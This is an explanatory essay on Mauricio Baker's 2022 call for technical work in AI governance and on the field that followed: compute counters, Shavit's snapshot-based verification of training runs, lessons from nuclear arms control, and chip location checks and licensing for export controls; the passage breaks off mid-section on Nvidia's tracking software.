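# "AI Governance Needs Technical Work": Mauricio Baker's 2022 agenda and what followed from it

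## The 2022 post: its argument, its list of work and the first objections

Mauricio Baker's *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) is a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. AI governance means steering AI through norms, regulations, laws and international agreements. Baker argues that such rules need enforcement, that nobody in 2022 had good enough ways to enforce them, and that engineers would have to develop better ones. Most of the essay lists what those engineers could work on.

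Baker also posted the text under the user name Mau on LessWrong, a related forum with a stronger interest in AI. That copy is time-stamped 5 September 2022, 22:28 UTC. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists two Stanford degrees, including a master's in computer science, and contract work for OpenAI's policy research team. He later spent two years at the research institute RAND and then began a doctorate at Oxford on how countries could oversee AI hardware, the first item on the post's list.

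Baker wrote for technically skilled readers of the forum. He argued that engineers could do technical work aimed at making governance succeed. He thought many readers saw only two ways to improve the course of AI, technical research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and non-technical work on governance.

### Basic terms and the definition

Companies train an AI model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. One complete training process is called a training run. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Training requires computing power, or compute, which researchers often measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The biggest runs need thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, connected in data centers. In *Hardware-Enabled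 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) attribute advances in AI capabilities largely to growth in training compute. That link helps explain why so many proposed rules start with hardware.

Verification means checking that a party to a rule or agreement is doing what it promised. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to do it: audits by people, software that leaves hard-to-falsify records, hardware that attests to what a developer has done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Baker's essay deals mostly with software and hardware.

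Baker defines technical work in AI governance as work that is technical, or draws heavily on technical expertise, and that affects the course of AI mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed. This excludes work that affects it mainly by solving technical safety problems or by building up the community of people who worry about them. A footnote widens the definition to include knowledge that helps decision-makers choose better interventions.

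The definition sorts work by its route to impact, which blurs the boundary between safety research and governance work. The same test for dangerous abilities in a model is safety research when a developer uses it to fix the model, and governance work when a regulator uses it to decide whether the developer may release the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published in 2024, kept the emphasis on supporting governance in its own definition.

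### What others had already proposed

Few of the individual ideas were new, and Baker did not claim they were. In the version of the essay that the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals gave its students, he credited conversations with governance researchers and earlier writing on particular kinds of technical work.

The main precursor, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), came out in April 2020 and was written by 59 people from companies, universities and think tanks. They observed that AI companies had published plenty of ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. They asked how a developer could make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be likely or unlikely. Their ten recommendations covered institutions (outside audits, for instance), software and hardware.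 Two of the hardware recommendations closely anticipate Baker's agenda: adding security features to AI chips, and having at least one AI lab account in great detail for the computing power behind a single project.

In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues went further and called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and must be made from materials that inspectors can count and track. Code, data and models, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy. They labelled this discussion exploratory and warned of major practical challenges.

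Verification of AI treaties also had its own literature by then. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defined verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations, and wrote that it "gives teeth to AI regulation". In 2026, the hardware firm Amodo recounted the field's history in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, without mentioning Baker. It dated the field's beginning to a multi-author paper published a month before GPT-3, which fits the April 2020 paper.

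Brundage and colleagues mostly had in mind a developer that wants to earn trust but can't prove its good conduct. Baker also planned for developers that want to cheat. His list includes hidden data centers and chips that stop working without permission, and nothing similar appears among the ten recommendations of 2020.

### The argument

Baker puts the reasoning into a few sentences and three footnotes. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

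1. Good outcomes from AI may need coordination between countries or companies, or regulation within countries.
2. Neither works unless someone can enforce it, that is, catch violators and penalise or stop them.
3. Decision-makers are much likelier to accept enforcement that exposes few secrets and is not extremely expensive.
4. In 2022 no good enough and acceptable methods existed.
5. So engineers need to make them.

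Baker's case for coordination rests on the familiar worry that, if each developer or country acts alone, competition may push them all to deploy capable systems before they are safe. An enforceable agreement to hold back would remove that pressure. For readers who think treaties are hopeless, Baker adds that one country, or a few like-minded ones, might lead the world in AI, in which case their domestic regulation could be enough. The claim about competition is easy to accept because it says only that this may happen, but readers who expect developers to be careful out of self-interest will find the rest of the argument less urgent.

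His claim about enforcement is stronger than the history of arms control supports. Brundage and colleagues point out that no higher authority can compel states to comply, and that states mostly rely on the threat of reciprocity. Brundage and colleagues also list weapons that states have held back from without any formal agreement, including neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris. Even when a violation is detected, punishment may not follow. The world knew that Bashar al-Assad had used chemical weapons in Syria, but he suffered minimal consequences. Engineers can help much more with detecting violations than with punishing them.

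Baker could have argued nearly as well from the weaker premise that enforcement matters most when cheating is advantageous and easy to hide. Each side then suspects the other of cheating and has a reason to cheat first. Training an AI system in a distant data center looks like such a case.

The historical record gives more support to the claim about secrets and cost. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that nuclear negotiators had faced pressure to make monitoring effective while also protecting state and commercial secrets and limiting disruption and expense. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote, explain that the openness that assures one side of the other's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. Engineers can reduce this trade-off, for instance with a device that reveals only a single number, but it is doubtful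 that they can remove it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that in AI the problems make each other worse. It says that better analysis detects more violations but also lets the inspector infer more of what the inspected side wanted to keep private, while limits on what the inspector sees leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more checking.

Baker supports his claim that methods were lacking by asking, rather than surveying the field, whether readers knew of any politically acceptable way to tell if someone was training an unsafe system in a distant data center. "Me neither", he wrote. The state of the hardware two years earlier makes his claim believable. According to Brundage and colleagues, secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that protect data even from someone who controls the rest of the machine, existed on general-purpose chips but not on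 specialised AI chips. Developers also had no common standard for reporting how much compute they had used. Some relevant techniques did exist, including remote attestation. In this technique, a machine uses a secret key in protected memory to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running, so that a distant party can check that the statement is authentic. Some of the work Baker wanted was therefore to adapt known security techniques to AI chips.

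The argument is weakest where it turns to engineers. If a valuable tool does not exist, engineers have a reason to try to build it, but no assurance that they can. Baker calls his hardware examples speculative and does not try to show that any of them would work. He also acknowledges that diplomats and policy analysts are necessary, but the post does not cover their work.

Baker's motivating analogy, which he calls limited, is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use a wide range of equipment to check that countries comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His later paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* shows one of the limits. The agency's safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on facilities that states had declared. The paper records that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other parties discovered the weapons programmes concerned,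 or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Even excellent instruments at declared sites reveal little about sites that inspectors do not know exist. Similarly, counters on known AI chips cover only part of the problem, and the search for hidden data centers deserves at least as much attention.

Baker also assumes that governance interventions tend to have more leverage than direct work on technical safety, a premise he calls "debatable" and does not defend. It is not part of this chain. He needs it only for his career advice, to explain why someone able to do alignment research might choose governance work instead. A reader can reject it and still agree that somebody should build enforcement tools.

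### The list of work

Baker's list begins with hardware. He suggests putting devices on network switches, which route data between chips, to identify especially large training runs. Chips training one model together must constantly exchange results, so a switch is a natural place to look for these runs. He also suggests on-chip devices that count computations, which would let an agency monitor how much compute each organisation or data center uses. Both would support rules that apply only above a certain size, which Baker expects to be much easier politically than rules for everyone who uses a computer.

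A calculation shows how a count would support such a rule. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second can complete about 2.6 × 10^21 in thirty days, so a thousand such chips can complete at most 2.6 × 10^24. If the law covered training runs above 10^25 operations, that cluster would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the threshold, and a regulator who knew the number of chips could rule out anything faster. An auditor could also compare the total with the compute that a company had reported for its projects and ask about any difference, a use that Brundage and colleagues had already described. They had also noted that a plain tally can mislead, because operations on 8-bit and 64-bit numbers make different demands on the hardware, and because a project that starts from an already trained model inherits compute that its own count leaves out.

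The most forceful hardware idea is a dead man's switch or another authorisation requirement. A chip with this feature would stop, or not start, unless it received permission. It could peacefully halt an organisation early in a harmful training run, without a court or sanctions committee having to act first.

Baker wants all such devices to be secure, privacy-preserving, cheap, tamper-indicating (showing afterwards that someone has interfered with them) and tamper-proof (resisting interference). He concedes that literal tamper-proofing may be impossible and would settle for a device that is prohibitively expensive to defeat at scale, or that destroys itself when someone tries. Every protective layer adds cost, which makes it harder to achieve all these properties together. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment that gives a rough sense of the effect on performance. Training a small image-recognition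 model inside a secure enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 outside it, and ended with an accuracy of 90.8%, against 92.4%. The differences are modest, but the experiment used an ordinary processor and a model far smaller than the systems Baker had in mind. Researchers had also found ways to break the assumptions behind some enclaves.

On the software side, auditing tools could reveal that a model has abilities which existing safety methods do not address, and a regulator could then forbid its release. Machine learning could search visual and infrared satellite images for secret data centers, video or device data for signs of tampering with the monitoring hardware, and public data for other violations.

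Baker suggests using physics to catch the most determined violators. Chips give off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and people who understand both might design instruments that detect hidden data centers from these emissions. He imagines portable equipment, equipment installed on site, and methods for analysing readings from a satellite or a nearby road. Baker says the method has to work even if an opponent shields the building or disguises its heat, but he does not propose how. This part of the list, which is the least detailed, addresses the weakness in the early nuclear safeguards.

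Information security has three roles in the essay, one for each kind of organisation that holds something worth stealing:

- At AI developers it protects model weights. A thief could deploy an unsafe model, and a developer who fears theft may rush out its own model with little testing in order to be first.
- At regulators it makes inspection tolerable. Cryptography could assure developers that nobody will leak their secrets, and assure the regulator that the data it receives are authentic.
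- At chip companies it helps to keep the supply chain concentrated in a few allied countries, which may make the chain easier to govern.

Keeping the supply chain in allied hands suits export controls better than a treaty between rivals. Baker does not discuss the tension.

Forecasting and technical standards involve less engineering. Forecasters estimate when particular AI capabilities will arrive, and Baker wants them to help set the numbers in regulations, such as how many FLOP should count as highly risky. He also wants estimates of how much it costs a developer to split a training run across several sites. If the cost is small, a regulator who watches only for large data centers will miss the run. Standards address the danger that researchers discover good safety methods but too few companies adopt them. Experts could translate the methods into precise specifications that laws could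 then refer to.

Baker adds that standards might let companies agree on guardrails without breaking antitrust law. But American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive conduct, as Brundage and colleagues had explained, so a safety purpose would not protect a standard that in effect restricted output or fixed prices.

The last two items are grantmaking or management, and advising. Some of the problems are ordinary technical ones that a funder could give to contractors or prize contestants with no interest in AI policy, provided that an expert had defined the problem well and could judge the results. Advisers would tell policymakers which engineering assumptions are safe to rely on. Baker thought much of this could be part-time work.

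Baker put the number of people then doing any of this work at roughly 8 to 15 full-time equivalents. The figure is one unnamed expert's estimate and covers only work aimed at especially large-scale risks. Many more people worked on chip security or technical standards for other reasons. The estimate is good enough to show that the field was small, and an April 2023 update for AI Safety Fundamentals raised it only to about 18 to 25.

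Baker later added a note naming four categories that the original had missed or underplayed: model evaluations, forecasts of hardware trends, cooperative AI (research on designing systems that avoid costly coordination failures), and AI control (overseeing and constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy). The 2022 text had already included evaluations as auditing software, and the note listed them separately. AI control fits his definition less well. A company that restrains its own untrustworthy model reduces the danger directly, whether or not any rule requires it, which looks more like safety work than governance work under the 2022 wording.

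### The first responses

The essay drew little discussion. Its only comment on LessWrong came from a doctoral student in hardware and machine learning, the kind of reader Baker wanted, who had been thinking about the same approach and offered to help. The Effective Altruism Forum copy drew two substantial comments.

One commenter supported the proposal and supplied better precedents than Baker had. The commenter wrote that new monitoring technology has often made arms control possible, as sensors at missile factories did for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces between the United States and the Soviet Union. The commenter also warned against pursuing technical perfection, citing work by Richard Burns. According to that work, engineers in the negotiations for a comprehensive nuclear test ban tried to perfect the monitoring system beyond what the parties needed politically. This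 delayed the talks and let opponents of the treaty present the system as an insufficient guarantee.

Pierce S. Corden's account of the test-ban negotiations describes a related difficulty. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations on Soviet territory and inspections of suspicious tremors, so that it could verify a ban on underground tests, and the negotiations failed. A year later the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. They banned all other tests, and each relied on its own means of observation to check the others. Baker's list of desirable properties leaves a similar problem open, because he asks for devices that are secure and tamper-proof but says little about how much assurance the parties would need to sign an agreement.

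The other commenter, a software engineer who had moved into technology policy, agreed with the title but objected that the essay did not say who would use these tools or how they would use them responsibly, given that the same tool can serve many actors with different aims. The commenter wanted new initiatives to state which actors they would and would not work with, and to deal with conflicts of interest and the legal questions that arise once a tool goes beyond voluntary use by one company. The commenter concluded that technical people risk serving the aims of others, and should give powerful clients their opinions as well as their expertise.

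This objection applies to Baker's argument itself. Baker asks that enforcement be acceptable to "relevant decision-makers", but they are the people who would hold the tools, and the condition protects no one else. If a chip runs only with permission, whoever grants permission has power over everyone who depends on the chip. A government could use that power against a dangerous project or against a rival company it disliked. Privacy-preserving design limits what the holder of a tool can see but does little to limit whose chips the holder can switch off, a problem that later designers of verification systems had to address.

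Baker replied that these were important considerations and that his post left much out. He had assumed that technical readers would have limited interest in governance questions and would already be inclined to think about the effects of their work, though he acknowledged that the second assumption might be too optimistic. He also asked whether any specific risks of misuse stood out, but nobody answered.

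## From a list of ideas to a named field, 2023 and 2024

Six months after Baker's post, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published the first full design for the kind of monitoring that Baker had sketched. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how a government could become confident that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit had in mind both a government overseeing its own companies and rival countries checking each other.

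A regulator could use the counters on Baker's list to learn how many operations a chip had performed. Shavit wanted inspectors to learn more, including what data went into a model and how well the model scored on agreed tests. He called the party under inspection the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. He assumed that the prover would cheat whenever it could still look compliant, possibly with help from a state's hackers.

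### How Shavit's design works

A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights across several. In this design, each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy its piece of the weights into the prover's own storage, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find different data that produces the same one. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

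The verifier cannot tell from a hash alone whether a run broke the rules, so the prover also has to save a transcript of every training run in the data center. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model from various points in the run. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the prover must produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier reruns only a few stretches between saved copies and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. The match cannot be exact because small variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions differ. Both sides would do this on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, so that the verifier could check the run against the rules without seeing the data or the weights.

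None of this helps if the prover owns chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit therefore proposed a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner and through any later sale. He thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

Inspectors would still have to examine a sample of chips by hand, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks leave damage that an expert can see. For each chip in the sample, an inspector would confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A prover that did not want foreigners in its data center could send the chips to a neutral site instead.

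### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors need to check only a random sample of chips. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than Shavit's, that 1% of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. The probability that 300 independently chosen chips all lack evidence is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 chips catch the company about 95% of the time. If the company had ten times as many chips but the same number with evidence, that share would fall to 0.1%, and inspectors checking 300 chips would miss the evidence about 74% of the time.

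Shavit derived a formula that starts from the size of the run. In the simplest case, where the run and the inspection period both last T days, the number of checks is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

p is the detection probability the verifier wants, and q is the chance that one random check finds evidence. H is the number of operations in the run and a is the number one chip performs per day, so H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing this by C, the prover's total number of chips, gives the smallest fraction of those chips that the run could use. The last factor is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot during the period, if it saves f per day on average. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a thirty-day period, that chance is 95%.

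Shavit's table applies this to a prover with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a verifier who wants a 90% chance of detection. Detecting a run of about 10^25 operations takes some 770 checks a year. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes about 24,000, equal to nearly a quarter of the fleet, so the method suits rules on the very largest runs. It can also miss runs just above the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped there, so the formula covers only runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier can correct for this by setting the detection threshold at half the limit.

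Shavit assumed a world total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. When the chips used for such a run are a small share of the total, the number of checks grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so each doubling of that power doubles the number of inspectors needed unless the 10^25 threshold rises too.

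### What the design left unsolved

Shavit offered a high-level design and a list of open problems, and said some of the guarantees might have to be weaker if the problems proved unsolvable. The hardest problem is making transcripts difficult to forge. Researchers had already studied the related problem of proving that one has trained a model oneself, but their methods had no proof of security, and others had found ways to fool them. A cheating prover in Shavit's setting is better placed than those attackers were, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training run.

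One promising defence is to make the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. Shavit did not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and much of its training data is created during the run. This limitation has become more serious as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning.

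AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to tell from the chip which kind of work it was doing. Until someone found one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips they allowed the verifier to monitor, a large concession in a system meant to detect cheating. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold were another gap, because many lacked the necessary security features and governments might not be able to find them.

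The design does not cover small training runs, and it cannot prevent someone from copying a finished model and running it on ordinary hardware.

### What Baker learned from nuclear arms control

Shavit's paper cites a then-forthcoming study by Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which appeared in April 2023. Baker (2023) examined the political half of the question, whether states would accept this sort of checking. He reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests.

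He found several similarities with AI. Reactors and AI chips both have legitimate uses, so inspectors have to catch misuse of equipment that its owner may lawfully keep. The equipment contains secrets even when the owner complies. Inspectors would check companies as well as governments, and the system would depend mainly on counting known items, such as uranium or chips.

Most of the differences make compliance harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for training a model. Nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from limited access to source code, hardware or models. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do. Some of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023, which made states less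 likely to accept expensive checks. Verification is easier for AI in that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, while uranium and the facilities that process it are more widely spread.

Baker concluded that two preparations, which he called "tall orders", would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that states had managed before. Engineers would have to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware once an inspector had access to it. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete verification system with enough legal authority to expand quickly when the political will arose.

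The history supports the advice to start small. The IAEA began with research reactors only, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their long-range ones. The largest reform came after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the world learned that it had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA then began to use powers it had neglected, and dozens of states agreed to give it new ones. Changes that the agency could adopt by majority vote spread quickly, while those that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer.

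In the study, Baker also counted four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In his 2022 post, Baker had hoped that heat and radiation sensors and satellite images would reveal secret data centers, but the nuclear record gives at least as much reason to rely on such tips.

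Baker's optimism depends on a generous test. He counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear verification system succeeded despite one at least as great. But one treaty may have overcome secrecy and another cost, while an AI treaty would have to overcome both at once. His conclusion also depends on engineers developing acceptable ways to check hardware. As evidence that they can, he cites Shavit, whose design still lacked a secure way to verify transcripts.

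### How the field got its name

By 2024 governments had begun writing rules that relied on tools of this kind. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared legal and policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China with what engineers could do at the time. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. But nobody could verify whether a large model was being trained, so the Commission would have to rely on the company's honesty. Baker had made much the same complaint two years earlier about rules that did not yet exist.

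One of the Chinese texts requires recommendation algorithms to promote mainstream values and "actively transmit positive energy". Reuel and colleagues treat this as a requirement that technology cannot yet reliably meet, alongside European rules on bias and American rules on privacy. A tool for meeting it reliably would make Chinese governance of AI more effective, but it would also make censorship more effective. Reuel and colleagues do not pursue this difficulty, which illustrates why the commenter in 2022 had asked who would use Baker's tools.

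The other half of the paper is about the lack of technical expertise in government. Reuel and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, though their source is a survey published in 2017. They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show the harm this lack of expertise can do. American aviation regulators did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes, and wrongly classed it as low-risk.

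The paper already used the phrase "technical AI governance" and promised a research agenda. That agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, came out the same year, and a peer-reviewed journal version followed in 2025. Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall led a group of 33 authors, including Baker. They defined the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI" and organized it by six capacities that a governing body needs and four targets to which it applies them: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The table below compares the capacities with Baker's list.

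| Capacity | Example of an open problem | Nearest item in the 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating models reliably | Auditing software |
| Access | Letting outside researchers study a model | No separate item |
| Verification | Confirming where a chip is and what it has computed | Counters on chips, devices on network switches |
| Security | Preventing the theft of models | Information security, tamper-proof hardware |
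| Operationalization | Turning legal goals into technical requirements | Standards |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Predicting AI's development and impact | Forecasting |

Pairing each of the first four capacities with each of the four targets gives sixteen groups of problems. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply to all targets at once. The catalogue contains 101 example research questions.

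Much of what the group added falls under data and deployment. They ask how an outsider could detect copyrighted or harmful material in a training set without access to the set, and how to label AI-generated images so that the label survives tampering. They also cover the environmental impact of data centers. Baker had written about dangers on the largest scale, whereas the 2024 catalogue is also useful to a regulator worried about copyright. This breadth makes the field easier for a university or a ministry to support, but it also means that technical AI governance can grow without an increase in the work Baker wanted.

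The two definitions are more alike than the two lists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* names three ways technical work can help governance: identifying where rules are needed, informing the choice between them, and enhancing the means to carry them out. Baker's definition had centred on the third. Both definitions leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer. The 2024 paper nonetheless includes models that resist harmful modification and methods for making a model forget part of its training, which many people would call safety research. The paper explains that it considers such measures only where they support governance, the same test Baker had used.

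The group was more guarded than Baker about what engineers can achieve. They warned against "techno-solutionism", meaning relying solely on technical fixes for social problems that often involve conflicts of values. They described many of their tools as speculative and took no position on whether anyone should adopt them. They also noted that hardware that reveals the secret development of a large model could be misused to spy on individuals who use the same chips lawfully. In their summary for policymakers, they called hardware mechanisms "largely unproven" for purposes such as verifying how people use computing power.

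### Did the post shape the field?

The case that the post influenced later work rests on its readers and Baker's personal ties. The AI Safety Fundamentals course assigned the post to its students, many of whom were looking for a way into the field. Baker co-wrote the 2024 agenda, as did people he had thanked in the post. He also appears to have been in touch with Shavit, who produced the first detailed design, since they thanked each other in their 2023 papers.

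Three papers that could have credited Baker's post do not cite it. Shavit cites Baker's arms-control study, and that study is the only entry under Baker's name in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Reuel and colleagues cite nothing by Baker. Academics often leave out forum posts even when they have learned from them, so the missing citations are weaker evidence that the post had no influence than they would be for a journal article.

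The 2024 group also searched two academic databases, Google Scholar and SSRN, for titles or abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation, and reported no results. Baker's title contains all the necessary words, but databases built for scholarly papers could easily miss an essay on a forum. The search shows that the academic literature had not taken up the idea under that name, but it doesn't show whether the people who ran the search had read Baker's post.

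Common causes could explain most of the resemblance. Brundage and colleagues had published many of the hardware ideas in 2020, and the 2024 agenda cites them. The new laws gave researchers a reason to look for missing tools whether or not they had read Baker. The post most likely recruited some people and gave newcomers a convenient summary, but the field would probably have taken roughly the same shape without it.

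### People and institutions

The field was still tiny when Shavit and Baker published their papers, with only 18 to 25 full-time equivalents by the April 2023 estimate. The 2024 agenda has 33 authors, but that number can't serve as a newer headcount because many of them worked mainly on other things.

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues could already direct technical people to two American fellowships, TechCongress and Horizon, which place them in policy jobs but are not only for AI. By 2026 there were fellowships in technical AI governance, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, had published a career review of the field. ICML hosted its second workshop on the subject that year. The workshop is a stronger sign of an established field than the career review, because ICML is one of the main conferences for machine-learning researchers of every kind, while 80,000 Hours belongs to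 the effective altruism community Baker was originally writing for.

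## Controls on chips and protection of model weights, 2024 to 2026

In October 2022, a month after Baker posted his essay, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Baker had wanted monitoring hardware mainly to catch dangerous training runs. Export controls gave the US government a more immediate use for it, since a chip sold legally in one country can be shipped on to another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on the government being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot chips that pass through third countries, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. The rules themselves do not give the government the means to do these things.

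Two American think tanks published reports in 2024 on chip features that might help govern AI. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security, and Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for RAND. The main proposals that year were location checks, licences that expire, and limits on linking chips together.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

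To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

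An owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear nearer than it is. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds would therefore rule out China. A reply after 20 milliseconds would not rule out either place, because a slow network could also delay a reply from Singapore. Each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server, so using several servers narrows the area where it could be.

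Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimated that the method would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of a few dozen H100 chips. But Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Tracking AI Chips*, puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to tell neighbouring data centers apart. The check locates the secret key, not the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. It also does not show who is using the chip.

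### Expiring licences and limits on linking chips

Kulp and colleagues describe a scheme called offline licensing, which is similar to Baker's dead man's switch. A regulator signs a digital licence, and the chip checks the signature before working at full speed. When the licence runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its performance until it receives another. Work that takes thirty days at full speed would then take more than eight years. The regulator could slow a smuggled chip without finding it, by not renewing its licence. The scheme has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

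Limits on linking chips are meant to stop an owner from assembling many permitted chips into one large training cluster. Aarne and colleagues discuss a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to keep communication outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending all the weights of a trillion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, would take about 33 minutes. Ordinary training methods exchange updates constantly, so they would become too slow to be practical.

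This is the least promising of the three proposals, because researchers have been developing training methods that need much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, but any fixed limit would become less effective as these methods improve. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would block frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing.

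### What shipping chips can already do

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, contains several useful parts, but Nvidia built them for cloud security and debugging, which are easier problems than stopping an owner who wants to cheat.

| Mechanism | Already in shipping chips | Still missing | Ansari's rating |
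|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Secret keys and a protected area that can sign replies | Strong resistance to physical tampering | Near-term in software; needs research in hardware |
| Counting operations | Counters for operations, memory use and power | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Needs research |
| Proving what a chip ran | Signed reports on a chip's firmware | Proof covering a whole training cluster | Needs research |
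| Expiring licence | Signature checks at start-up | A shut-off that withstands a hostile owner | Needs research; near-term for versions built on existing security features |
| Limits on linking chips | Fast links within a group | The limit itself | Speculative |

The main obstacle to building the missing parts is time. One design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each must receive permission for its part of the chip to keep working. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A firm that started in January 2024 would reach that point between mid-2029 and the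 start of 2032.

The mechanisms that work today are mostly administrative: cloud companies' billing records, power meters, inspections and export controls. Baker's claim that governance needs technical work is strongest for counters and licences, but governments have been able to do a fair amount without either.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Senate hearing

Location checks have advanced fastest. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that tracks the location of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Customers install a program on their servers that uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track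 GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the software also checks cryptographically that each GPU is running approved firmware.

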